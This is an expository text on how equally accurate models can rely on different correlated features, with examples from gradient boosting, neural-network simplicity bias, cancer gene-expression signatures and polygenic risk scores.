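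They tested the explanation on five features with equal effects and correlations of 0.9. In a single boosted model, importance became more concentrated on one feature as the number of trees grew. When they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the concentration stayed flat. On a breast cancer dataset, their averaging method raised the agreement score between repeated importance rankings from 0.38 to 0.93. Retraining with new seeds and averaging the results reached 0.86. Averaging would not have helped this much if every run had favoured the same feature, so a single model's choice of feature was largely arbitrary. The averaged ranking is more reproducible, but it spreads credit across the correlated features and does not show which one is the cause.

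### Gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error. This process can select one of several equally accurate solutions without any explicit penalty. If two inputs to a linear model are exact copies, their weights receive the same adjustment at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If the weights must sum to 1 to fit the data, they both end at 0.5 when they start at 0, but end at 1 and 0 when they start at 0.7 and −0.3.

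A linear model with more weights than records can usually fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. This solution depends on the units in which features are measured. If one of two copies of a feature has values ten times as large, the minimum-norm solution draws about 99% of its prediction from that copy, because the same weight on it has ten times the effect.

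When two inputs are near-duplicates, the data determine the difference between their weights, but gradient descent learns it slowly. In the worked example, it learns the total weight 199 times as fast as the difference. When it has learned 99% of the total, the weights are about 0.51 on the cause and 0.48 on the proxy. A developer who stops training there gets almost the same equal split as ridge would give.

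The starting weights matter much more in a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network called a random-feature model, which computes

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx).

Here W is a matrix of random weights that training leaves unchanged, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and θ is the set of output weights that training adjusts. When there are at least as many output weights as records, θ is the minimum-norm fit. The comparison is between networks that differ only in their random W, in the limit where the numbers of records, inputs and output weights are all very large.

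Any two such networks have practically the same in-distribution error, but their prediction functions are almost as different as that error allows. For any one network, D'Amour and colleagues can find a small, constant shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error. The same shift barely affects a network with a different W, which is vulnerable to a shift in a different direction. They chose these shifts to increase the error as much as possible, so the result does not measure how often an ordinary change of hospital or camera would cause such a failure. The inputs in this analysis are uncorrelated, so correlation does not cause these failures.

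### Neural networks with redundant features

In other experiments, networks consistently relied on the easier of two signals. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties each predicted the label perfectly. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then tested how well a linear classifier could read each property from the networks' internal activations. Colour was easier to read than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to read than texture when those two did. The order was the same in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the neglected property harder to read than before.

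A property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output, so Hermann and Lampinen also measured directly which features a network relied on. They built a dataset with an easy feature, which a linear model could extract, and a hard one, which required a nonlinear combination of inputs. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easy one. The network was able to learn the hard feature, since it used that feature when the easy one was nearly uninformative.

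In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme version of this preference. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled one feature's values among the test cases, which breaks the feature's link to the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depends entirely on that feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network ignores it.

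One of their datasets stacked a handwritten digit, either 0 or 1, on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle alone was enough to determine the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy while each of the complex features allowed 100%, and the networks still relied only on the simple one. Training can therefore settle on a simple feature even when a model that used a complex one would score higher in-distribution.

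Later work has proved parts of this pattern for small networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) shows that if one feature can separate the classes linearly, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on that feature, however many complex features are available. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) finds that when simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, a network can effectively lose the other features it had at the start of training.

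### Why easy features crowd out others

*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, traces the effect to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With labels of −1 and 1, each training case affects the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the label times the network's output. This factor is 0.5 when the network favors neither label (m = 0) and about 0.007 when it classifies the case correctly and confidently (m = 5). Once the network can classify cases confidently using a feature it learned quickly, those cases have little further effect on the weights, so the network learns little about a second feature from them.

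Pezeshki and colleagues say one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength. In a small demonstration, they moved two curved groups of points slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then stopped using the vertical position of the points and learned an almost straight boundary. Penalising the size of the network's outputs restored the curved boundary, because the penalty discourages the very confident predictions that shut off learning. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore it.

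What makes a feature easy to learn depends on more than its simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They varied predictivity and availability separately in artificial data. Because the features were correlated, even the best classifier would use both to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the more available feature than that classifier did.

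Networks often relied too much on the more available feature, even when it was less predictive. In one setting, the available feature was 85% predictive and had 64 times the amplitude of a feature that was 90% predictive. Deeper networks showed a larger bias. Linear models showed little bias, probably because the features were not exact copies, so the data determined the models' weights. In images where the colours of a circle and a square predicted the label, enlarging one object increased reliance on its colour. This may help explain why image networks often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

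These networks all started from random weights and were trained on artificial or deliberately combined data. A pretrained model starts with features it learned elsewhere, so a complex signal such as a bird's shape may already be easy to extract. Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining an untrained network to predict which features it will use. One could try the same check on a pretrained model before training it further, but Hermann and Lampinen's experiments do not show how well it would work.

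### Systematic preference and arbitrary choice

A model's preference for one signal is systematic if nearly every training run relies on that signal, as with the digits in Shah and colleagues' images, and arbitrary if it changes with details unrelated to the task, as in gradient boosting. Retraining with new seeds can distinguish the two for neural networks and boosted models, but not for an ordinary lasso, which gives the same answer whenever it runs on the same data. For a lasso, the analyst has to resample the records instead.

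The same network may always rely on an easy feature over a hard one, while which of two equally easy features it uses may depend on the random seed. Feature difficulty also seems to affect how much training runs vary. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, networks trained on an easy feature had more similar internal representations across runs than networks trained on a hard one.

If training chooses between signals arbitrarily, averaging many runs makes the result more reproducible. Alternatively, developers can stress-test the runs and keep one that relies on the intended signal. Neither approach helps much with a systematic preference, because all the runs share it. Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles, which average several networks, did not correct the bias towards simple features. Correcting it requires a change to the training, such as a penalty on confident outputs.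 Morwani and colleagues trained each new network on features that earlier ones had not used, and the combined model was more robust to random noise in the inputs.

Before changing the training, developers should check whether the failure is structural by removing the proxy and retraining, as with the timestamp in the kidney example. If the score stays the same, the cause is not structural. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the proxy may have carried information of its own or the network may have failed to learn the harder signal.

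If 20 retrained copies of a model all fail the same stress test, up to about 14% of random seeds could still produce one that passes, at 95% confidence. More runs might produce such a model, but if training strongly favors one signal, this could take hundreds of runs or never succeed.

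## Gene panels that differ but predict equally well

Researchers who study gene expression often want the list of important genes more than the prediction. Laboratories may spend years studying a gene on a published list but do no work on an equally predictive gene that is missing from it.

### Why genes rise and fall together

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and many of these copies are instructions for making a protein. Gene-expression data record how much RNA from each gene a tissue sample contains. One sample can yield over 20,000 numbers.

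Many of these numbers rise and fall together because cells control genes in groups. Proteins called transcription factors can switch on many genes in a pathway at once, where a pathway is a set of genes whose proteins contribute to the same process. One family of transcription factors, E2F, helps regulate cell division. Solé, Bonifaci and colleagues (2009) found in *Biological Convergence of Cancer Signatures* that E2F binding patterns were unusually common near the genes in about 45% of the gene lists they examined. The mixture of cells in a sample also creates correlations. A tumour with many immune cells will have more RNA from all the genes active mainly in those cells.

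A model can estimate how fast a tumour's cells are dividing from any of a large number of genes. If fast division predicts relapse, all of these genes will too, including those that have no effect on relapse.

### Many gene lists from one dataset

A signature, or gene panel, is a list of genes whose activity researchers use to predict an outcome. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a 70-gene signature for predicting whether a breast cancer would spread, based on about 25,000 genes in 78 tumours. Signatures from other laboratories shared few genes with it, but those laboratories had studied different patients and used different equipment and statistical methods, which might have explained the mismatch.

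In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) repeated one analysis on one dataset, changing only which patients they used to select the genes. This produced many lists that predicted survival equally well but shared few genes. In a conference abstract with the same title, Kela, Ein-Dor and Getz (2005) give three reasons: many genes are correlated with survival, the correlations are nearly equal, and each one fluctuates strongly between subsets of patients. Small chance differences then determine which genes rank highest, which is why the group later estimated that a stable list would require thousands of patients.

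Signatures with different genes could give most patients the same prognosis. In *Concordance among Gene-Expression-Based Predictors for Breast Cancer*, Fan and colleagues (2006) applied five predictors to the same 295 tumours. Four of the five agreed significantly about individual patients. The 70-gene signature and the recurrence score, which were both entering clinical use, agreed on 77 to 81% of patients. They concluded that the four predictors were probably tracking the same biological characteristics.

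*A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* (Reyal, van Vliet and colleagues, 2008) applied nine signatures to 1,127 tumours. The signatures performed very similarly overall, but all nine assigned the same risk group to only 50% of patients. This is compatible with the earlier result, because if nine signatures are unanimous on half the patients, the average pair agrees on between 72% and 89% of all patients, depending on how the votes split on the rest. Even at 80% agreement, one patient in five would get a different prognosis if the hospital had used the other test, which is an example of predictive multiplicity.

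### Random genes also predict survival

Venet and colleagues (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random sets of genes of the same size. Most random sets were significantly associated with survival. Eleven of the published signatures had a weaker association than the median random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random sets.

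The likely reason is that many genes track cell division. According to *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks*, Venet and colleagues found that the successful random signatures were significantly associated with these genes. A random set does not need many of them to predict well. If 10% of all genes tracked cell division, more than 99% of random sets of 50 genes would include at least one.

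*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises two main objections. One is that Venet and colleagues counted an association in either direction as a success, whereas a biological signature should predict whether high activity means a good or bad prognosis. This objection is fair, because counting both directions gives random gene sets an extra way to succeed.

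The other objection is that the unrelated signatures were tested on only one group of patients, and that a random signature would fail on others. The evidence for this is that signatures optimised by computer on one group were useless on the rest. But those signatures probably failed because they had been fitted to chance patterns in the first group. A random set of genes is not fitted to any data, so it cannot fail for that reason. If random sets work because they track cell division, they should work in other breast cancer patients too. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* obtained similar results with 48,000 random sets, but it used the same patients, so it does not answer the objection.

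The effect may be weaker in other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a search through more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 were associated with outcome in all of the first three patient groups, and none of those were associated with outcome in a fourth. This test was much stricter than the one for breast cancer, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

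### Accurate models built from low-ranked genes

Even the genes least important to a model can be enough for accurate predictions. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression Profiling by Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches*, trained logistic regressions and neural networks on five datasets. One dataset covered 14,373 genes in 1,384 samples of breast tumours and healthy breast tissue. They ranked the genes by importance to each model, then trained new models on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked genes.

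Logistic regression matched the best accuracy with only the ten highest-ranked genes, but it also did so with the 100 lowest-ranked. About 90% of the genes differed in average activity between the tumours and the healthy tissue, so almost any 100 genes would contain plenty of information. Some of these differences may be technical, since many of the healthy samples came from a different research programme than the tumours, although the same software processed both. Distinguishing five subtypes of breast cancer took about 500 genes, but the gap in accuracy between high-ranked and low-ranked genes was still small.

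When limited to a small set of genes, a neural network predicted better with genes selected by standard statistical tests than with the top-ranked genes, which were the ones it had relied on most.

In *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023) classified samples into 33 cancer types. A logistic regression kept its predictions with only its 49 most important genes. But they had to remove about 817 of the top genes to disrupt those predictions, because the remaining genes carried the same information. Using only 800 random genes also gave good accuracy, even when they did not include the most important ones.

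Telling tumours from healthy tissue, or one organ's cancer from another's, is easier than predicting survival. Genes may therefore be less interchangeable on harder tasks than they were in these experiments.

### How the strength of a penalty changes the ranking

Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, compared models trained on the same patients with different penalty strengths. The data were 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal tissue samples from TCGA, a public collection of cancer data, and the features were the 1,000 genes that varied most between samples. Bensmail split the samples into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted 100 logistic regressions on each split, 10,000 in total. All the models penalised squared weights, as ridge regression does, and within each split they differed only in the strength of that penalty. Each penalty strength has a single best-fitting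 model, so random seeds did not affect the weights.

For each model, Bensmail calculated how much each gene contributed to the output, called the gene's attribution, and averaged it over 200 test patients. The gene-level results here come from an attribution method called LIME. Attributions from a second method, SHAP, depended on the penalty in the same way.

The models were 98.4% accurate on average. Models with strong penalties were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those with weak penalties, and the two groups made the same prediction in 99% of cases. Their gene rankings differed much more, with only about 34 of the top 50 genes shared between the two extremes of penalty strength. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong penalties and in none under weak penalties. The gene CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits under strong penalties and 87 under weak penalties.

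Bensmail treats the two groups as equally accurate because they differ by less than one percentage point, a tolerance that Marx and colleagues also used. This tolerance is generous when the error rate is only 1.6%, because it would count a model with over 60% more errors as equally accurate. The gap of 0.21 points is about an eighth of all errors, and strong penalties gave higher accuracy in 96 of the 100 splits.

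Other evidence also favours the genes from the strongly penalised models. Bensmail took the twelve genes most specific to each group of models and checked them separately at 30 tissue collection sites. Ten of the strong-penalty genes differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most sites, compared with only five of the weak-penalty genes. Several of the other weak-penalty genes seem to indicate which organ a sample came from. Boosted decision trees trained on the same data also tended to use the strong-penalty genes. However, the default setting in scikit-learn, a popular software library, was in the weak-penalty range in every split.

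### How the search grid determines the reported panel

Analysts rarely know the best penalty strength in advance, so they try a grid of values. Some then average the attributions of all the fitted models, expecting the average to be more reliable than any single model. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who worked this way. Each drew ten of the splits, fitted a model at each of ten penalty strengths on every split, averaged the resulting 100 sets of attributions and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports, and its median rank in the averaged attributions was 113th.

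The software expresses the penalty as a number C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Bensmail moved the grid to seven positions without changing its width and repeated the simulation at each. The table shows four of these positions. The third column covers 11 genes that regularly reached the top 50 only under the strongest penalties, and the last column covers 4 that did so only under weak ones.

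| Centre of the grid (C) | Typical C of the model closest to the panel | Strong-penalty genes in the panel | Weak-penalty genes in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across all 350 simulated analysts, the rank correlation between the centre of the grid and the C of the closest model was 0.92. Averaging weights each part of the range by the number of grid points in it. The grid in the first simulation ran from 0.01 to 10 and had only one of its ten points among the strongest penalties, so the other nine outweighed it.

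The position of the grid could also change which genes a laboratory studies next. Bensmail set aside 25 genes that ranked highly at every penalty strength and took the next ten from each report as a shortlist. Grids centred on 0.01 and 10 gave shortlists that shared an average of 2.4 genes, although their models' average accuracy differed by only 0.06 percentage points.

Bensmail also measured whether any single model relied on the reported genes together. Panel provenance is the largest share of a panel that appears in the top genes of any one of the models behind it:

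provenance(P) = the maximum over all models i of |P ∩ Tᵢ| / |P|

Here P is the reported panel and Tᵢ is the list of top genes from model i. In the first simulation the average provenance was 0.82, so the closest model's list typically contained 41 of the panel's 50 genes. In 43 of the 50 reports, the panel combined strong-penalty and weak-penalty genes more fully than any of the 100 models behind it. The accuracy of those models is therefore weak evidence of how well the panel's genes predict together.

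An alternative to averaging is to keep only genes that rank in the top 50 in at least 70% of the models. This gave panels of about 24 genes, all of which appeared together in a real model. But the panels contained none of the 11 strong-penalty genes, because a gene that ranks in the top 50 at only one grid point in ten cannot meet the 70% threshold.

These results apply to analysts who combine models from across a grid of penalties. Many analysts instead choose the single penalty that predicts best on held-out data, so their panel describes one fitted model. Bensmail did not measure which end of the range such a model usually comes from, and did not test the lasso.

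### Refitting a published workflow

Bensmail also reconstructed a workflow that Lewis and Kemp published in 2021 for predicting resistance to radiation from gene activity in 915 tumours. Refitting it on 20 random resamples of the patients gave an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 in the original study. Any two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. Bensmail then averaged the attributions to produce a 50-gene panel. The closest refit had 23 of those genes in its top 50, and no gene on the panel was in the top 50 of all 20 refits.

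The disagreement between the lists came from refitting the model, not from calculating the attributions on different patients. When Bensmail applied two refits to the same 40 patients, the lists still differed about as much, but one refit applied to two separate groups of 40 gave nearly the same list for both. An independently processed version of the data gave similar results.

Unlike the logistic regressions within each split, these refits were trained on different patients, and their AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. Chance differences between samples may therefore explain much of the disagreement, as with the breast cancer lists, even though the samples overlapped substantially. Each refit held out 183 patients for testing, so any two refits shared about 80% of their remaining patients.

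### Whether correlation is the cause

Two checks suggest that correlation between genes makes the ranking depend on the penalty, though Bensmail does not claim to have shown this. In artificial data with two copies of one informative feature, the split of attribution between the copies varied widely from model to model. When the data instead had two independent features that were both necessary, the models' attributions agreed.

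For the other check, Bensmail replaced the genes with 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of genes. The models' attributions became almost identical, while accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points. However, the replacement also discarded much of the detail in the data and changed what the attributions refer to, and either change could make the models look more alike. Bensmail has not attempted a decisive test, which would remove the correlations but keep the same genes, penalty and number of features.

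Ridge regression gives another reason to suspect correlation. If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor, so changing the penalty's strength cannot change the order of the weights. If features are correlated, a stronger penalty spreads weight more evenly among them, which can change the order. This reasoning is exact for linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression, so correlation is a likely cause but has not been proven.

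### Whether different panels reflect the same biology

Some researchers argue that the exact genes hardly matter, because different panels contain different genes from the same pathways. They usually support this with enrichment tests, which check whether a panel contains more genes from a pathway than expected by chance.

Shen, Chinnaiyan and Ghosh (2008), in *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, ran such tests on six signatures. The 70-gene signature and a 512-gene signature related to wound healing shared only two genes but were enriched for 142 of the same gene sets. Four of the signatures shared 18 enriched sets out of 661, several of them related to oestrogen. They estimated the probability of so much overlap arising by chance at 0.0002, and concluded that the lack of shared genes "should not be considered problematic".

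The overlap as a whole is probably real, but the evidence for any particular gene set is weak. Shen and colleagues counted a set as enriched if its p-value was below 0.3, rather than the usual 0.05. Four independent tests would all meet that threshold by chance 0.8% of the time, or for about five of 661 sets. In nine of the 18 shared sets, the 70-gene signature contributed only one gene.

In *Genes and functions from breast cancer signatures*, Huang, Murphy and Xu (2018) compared a larger set of 33 signatures and found more overlap in functions than in genes. Of 2,239 genes, 238 (11%) appeared in at least two signatures, as did 429 of 1,979 enriched functions (22%). Most of the shared functions involved the cell cycle, but most functions still appeared in only one signature. Some of the difference between genes and functions is expected, because one function covers many genes and related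 functions overlap. Solé and colleagues examined signatures from 24 studies of several cancers and also found convergence on cell division and cell death.

Reyal and colleagues identified cell division as a common theme too, but found that immune response and RNA splicing predicted outcomes independently. If signatures weight these processes differently, that could help explain why their predictions differ for so many patients.

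Bensmail's logistic regressions neither support nor refute the reply. Bensmail tested 200 panels for enriched pathways, one strong-penalty and one weak-penalty panel from each split, and found enrichment in only one panel. The test could detect only large effects, so this result does not show that strong-penalty and weak-penalty panels reflect the same biology. The test easily found 30 related genes that Bensmail planted in a panel, but it missed a planted group of 8. The 1,000 starting genes were also concentrated in a few functions, which made further enrichment hard to detect. A second test, which used the attributions of all the genes, found no gene set that distinguished strong from weak penalties in most splits.

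The radiation study is better evidence against the reply because it used all 22,835 measured genes for comparison. Half of the 20 refits had no enriched pathway, and no pathway was enriched in more than two. When Bensmail lengthened the lists from 50 genes to 500, one pathway was enriched in all 20, but the recurring pathways were broad sets involved in basic cell functions. Long lists may also explain some of the convergence among breast cancer signatures, two of which had more than 400 genes.

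The reply is therefore reasonable for breast cancer prognosis, where cell division and oestrogen have a large influence, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Even in breast cancer, a shared pathway is weak evidence that a panel has identified important genes, since random panels can also track cell division. A doctor who only needs a prognosis may not mind which genes a test measures, but the choice matters to a company looking for a drug target, because one gene may control the pathway while another only responds to it.

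### Reporting groups of genes

Researchers could report each selected gene together with the genes that might have taken its place. Reyal and colleagues did something similar. Before looking for common functions, they expanded each signature to include every gene whose rank correlation with one of its members was above 0.7 in absolute value.

Bontonou and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea on simulated data, where they knew which pathways were overactive in each class. The highest-ranked genes for a logistic regression included 72% of the genes from those pathways when the pathways did not overlap, and 43% when they did. Spreading each gene's importance score over the genes correlated with it raised these figures to 100% and 96%. The simulation favours this method because genes in the same pathway were strongly correlated by design. In real tissue, genes can also be correlated because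 they are active in the same type of cell.

Short gene panels are still common. *An interpretable semiparametric Bayesian machine learning model for high-dimensional circulating epigenetic signatures* (Bhandari, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selected eight genes out of 14,147 to distinguish people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from people without it, and reached an AUC of 0.96 on held-out participants. The features were chemical marks on DNA in the blood rather than RNA, but the same problem arises. Bhandari and colleagues note that a selected gene may represent a whole correlated group, and in their simulations with correlated features the method made more false discoveries than its target allowed. A list of close substitutes for each of the eight genes would let other researchers see which choices were nearly arbitrary.

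As with cluster stability selection, the results depend on how researchers form the groups. Groups based on known pathways, for example, favour genes that scientists have already studied. Bensmail makes a similar point about filtering genes by their known functions, and recommends reporting the competing panels and the grid that produced them. To find out which genes in a group affect the disease, a laboratory would have to change the activity of one gene without changing the others.

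## Genetic variants inherited together and polygenic risk scores

People's DNA differs at millions of positions. Most of these differences have no effect on health, but many of them still predict disease because people tend to inherit them together with a variant that does affect health. Geneticists who build risk scores therefore face the same problem as researchers who select gene panels, but their samples often include hundreds of thousands of people. They can also test whether a score still predicts disease in populations where the correlations between variants are different.

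### From variants to a risk score

A genetic variant is a version of the DNA sequence at a given position that only some people carry. People have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, so they carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, and this number is the feature in the model.

Each chromosome that a parent passes on is usually made up of a few long segments from the parent's own two copies. Variants that lie close together therefore tend to stay together for many generations, and geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium.

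To find variants that predict a trait, researchers run a genome-wide association study, which tests each variant separately. A variant with a real effect then makes its correlated neighbours look important too. A polygenic risk score adds up the variants that a person carries:

score = β1 × copies of variant 1 + β2 × copies of variant 2 + …

Each β is a weight based on the variant's estimated effect. If researchers included every associated variant, they would count some effects many times. For example, ten variants almost perfectly correlated with one causal variant would together contribute almost ten times its effect.

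The usual remedy is clumping, which keeps one representative of each correlated cluster:

1. Take the variant with the strongest statistical evidence of association, called the index variant.
2. Put nearby variants into its cluster if their correlation with it exceeds a threshold.
3. Repeat with the strongest variant that does not yet belong to a cluster.
4. Build the score from the index variants alone.

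Other methods keep most of the variants and reduce their weights to account for the correlations. *Polygenic risk scores in neurological disorders* describes two of these methods, LDpred2 and PRS-CS, as predicting better than simple clumping. Both spread each effect over many correlated variants, much as ridge regression does.

An index variant may not be causal. Sampling error can give a variant near the causal one the strongest association, and the causal variant may be missing from the data.

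### Why a marker can fail in another population

Suppose one variant raises eye pressure by 1 unit per copy, and a nearby marker has no effect. In the table, both are equally common in two populations, but they occur together more often in population A.

| Out of 100 chromosomes | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variant and marker | 27 | 18 |
| Causal variant only | 3 | 12 |
| Marker only | 3 | 12 |
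| Neither | 67 | 58 |
| Correlation | 0.86 | 0.43 |

In population A, 90% of the chromosomes with the marker also carry the causal variant, compared with 4% of those without it. A study there would estimate that each copy of the marker raises eye pressure by 0.86 units. In population B, the percentages are 60% and 17%, so the estimate would be only 0.43 units.

A model that uses the marker with its weight from population A removes 73% of the squared error that the causal variant would remove in that population. In population B, the same model removes none of it. The marker is still somewhat predictive there, but its weight is twice what it should be, and the resulting errors cancel the benefit. A model that used the causal variant would work equally well in both populations.

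Correlations between variants differ across populations because the populations have different histories. A new variant first appears on a single chromosome, alongside the variants already there. Reshuffling then weakens these associations over the generations, while chance events, such as a small group founding a new population, can create or strengthen others. Two markers that are equally good stand-ins in population A may therefore differ greatly in how well they work in population B.

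### One thousand scores for eye pressure

D'Amour and colleagues tested how much the choice of representative variant matters, using data from UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers in the United Kingdom. They predicted intraocular pressure, the fluid pressure inside the eye, which doctors measure to assess the risk of glaucoma.

An association study found 4,054 variants linked to eye pressure. PLINK, the standard software, grouped them into 129 clusters, an average of about 31 per cluster. Each variant in a cluster lay within 250,000 DNA letters of the index variant and had a squared correlation with it of at least 0.5. This threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, so the variants in a cluster were similar but far from identical.

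D'Amour and colleagues then made 1,000 sets of 129 variants, each with one variant from every cluster. One set contained PLINK's index variants, and they drew the variants in the other 999 at random. For each set, they trained a ridge regression on 82,309 British participants, adding age, sex and body mass index as features. They tested the models on 9,662 other British participants and 14,898 "non-British" ones. The labels "British" and "non-British" reflected genetic similarity to people who described themselves as British, not nationality.

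The 1,000 models had similar errors on the British test set, where the model using the index variants did slightly better than those using randomly chosen variants. On the "non-British" set, the errors were higher and varied much more, and that model had no advantage. Most models outperformed one that used only age, sex and body mass index, but by widely varying amounts. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the two test sets was only 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.070 to 0.20. Choosing a model for the "non-British" group by its performance on British data would therefore have been little better than choosing at random.

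The wider spread is probably due to differences in linkage disequilibrium. Small samples can't explain it, because the "non-British" test set was the larger of the two. Differences in how common the variants are may also contribute. If the marker in the earlier example were on 50% of population B's chromosomes rather than 30%, the model would predict an average eye pressure 0.34 units higher, even if the causal variant were no more common. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of linkage disequilibrium. It also did not identify the causal variants, so it does not show how well a score built from them would have transferred.

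### Equally accurate scores, different people at risk

Patients can get conflicting results from different scores even in the population for which researchers built them. *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared two published scores for each of three diseases in White British participants.

| Disease | Variants in the two scores | AUC of each score | Correlation between scores | Share of one top 1% also in the other | Share of one top 5% also in the other |
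|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 313 and 118,388 | 0.63 and 0.64 | 0.65 | 23.1% | 35.7% |
| Hypertension | 267 and 884 | 0.57 and 0.59 | 0.66 | 22.9% | 35.8% |
| Dementia | 57 and 39 | 0.55 and 0.57 | 0.51 | 22.7% | 40.0% |

Of the women in the top 1% for breast cancer risk on one score, about 3% were in the bottom 60% on the other. Most of the rest were between the 80th and 99th percentiles on the second score, so it still put their risk above average. But a clinic using that score would not have offered them whatever it reserves for the top 1%.

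Moderate disagreement between two risk scores looks severe when they are compared by who falls above a cut-off. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.65 should share about 22% of their top 1% and 35% of their top 5%. Clifton and colleagues found almost exactly these overlaps for breast cancer. Even at a correlation of 0.95, about a third of the people in the top 1% on one score would not be in the top 1% on the other.

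The disagreement is greater when there are more scores to choose from. Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, calculated 48 scores for 171,095 people in All of Us, a US research programme with participants of diverse ancestry. When they put each score into a model of who had heart disease, 46 of the models performed equally well to within 0.02 in both AUC and Brier score, a measure of the error in predicted probabilities. Yet 20% of participants were in the top 5% of risk on at least one score and the bottom 5% on at least one other.

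That 20% depends heavily on the number of scores. With 46 unrelated scores, about 82% of people would have at least one result at each extreme, compared with only 0.5% with two unrelated scores. The intraclass correlation is a better summary. It is 1 if all scores give a person the same result and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance, and here it was 0.373.

The tolerance of 0.02 was also generous. The models included age and sex, which predict heart disease well by themselves, so a weak genetic score might lower a model's AUC only slightly. Some of the 46 scores may therefore have been noticeably worse measures of genetic risk than others. But this does not explain all of the disagreement, because Clifton and colleagues found plenty of disagreement even between scores whose own AUCs were within 0.02 of each other.

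Switching to a newly published polygenic risk score can also change which patients a hospital considers to be at high genetic risk. *Instability of high polygenic risk classification and mitigation by integrative scoring* (2025) compared the best scores from successive publications on three traits. The scores had fairly consistent associations with the traits, but the people in the top 10% varied widely from score to score.

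In *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores in the prevention of disease*, Hingorani (2025) argues that the scores are too weak for screening. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of people who stay healthy, the median score across 28 common diseases detects only 11% of those who become ill, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62. If 10% of the population will develop the disease, only about one in five people who test positive will. Agreement between different scores would make the results more consistent but not much more useful, because the scores predict disease so weakly.

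### Where the disagreement comes from

Besides interchangeable variants, sampling error can also make scores disagree. Every weight in a score is an estimate, and the errors add up over hundreds or thousands of variants. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with true genetic risk and their errors are independent, their correlation with each other will be 0.64, about what Clifton and colleagues found for two of their three diseases. Imprecise effect estimates could make scores disagree this much even if geneticists knew exactly which variants were causal.

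Errors in published scores are often correlated because many scores come from the same association studies. The two breast cancer scores relied largely on data from one consortium, and both dementia scores took their weights from one study of Alzheimer's disease. Much of the disagreement within each pair must therefore come from how researchers selected and weighted the variants. One breast cancer score used a strict cut-off and stepwise selection, while the other used a penalised regression that kept over 100,000 variants.

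Clifton and colleagues also checked how many variants in the older score had a close substitute in the newer one, meaning either the same variant or one with a squared correlation above 0.8. The share was 72% for breast cancer and 79% for hypertension, but only 23% for dementia. Replacing a variant with a close substitute changes predictions very little within one population, so variants without a substitute and differences in weights probably account for more of the disagreement.

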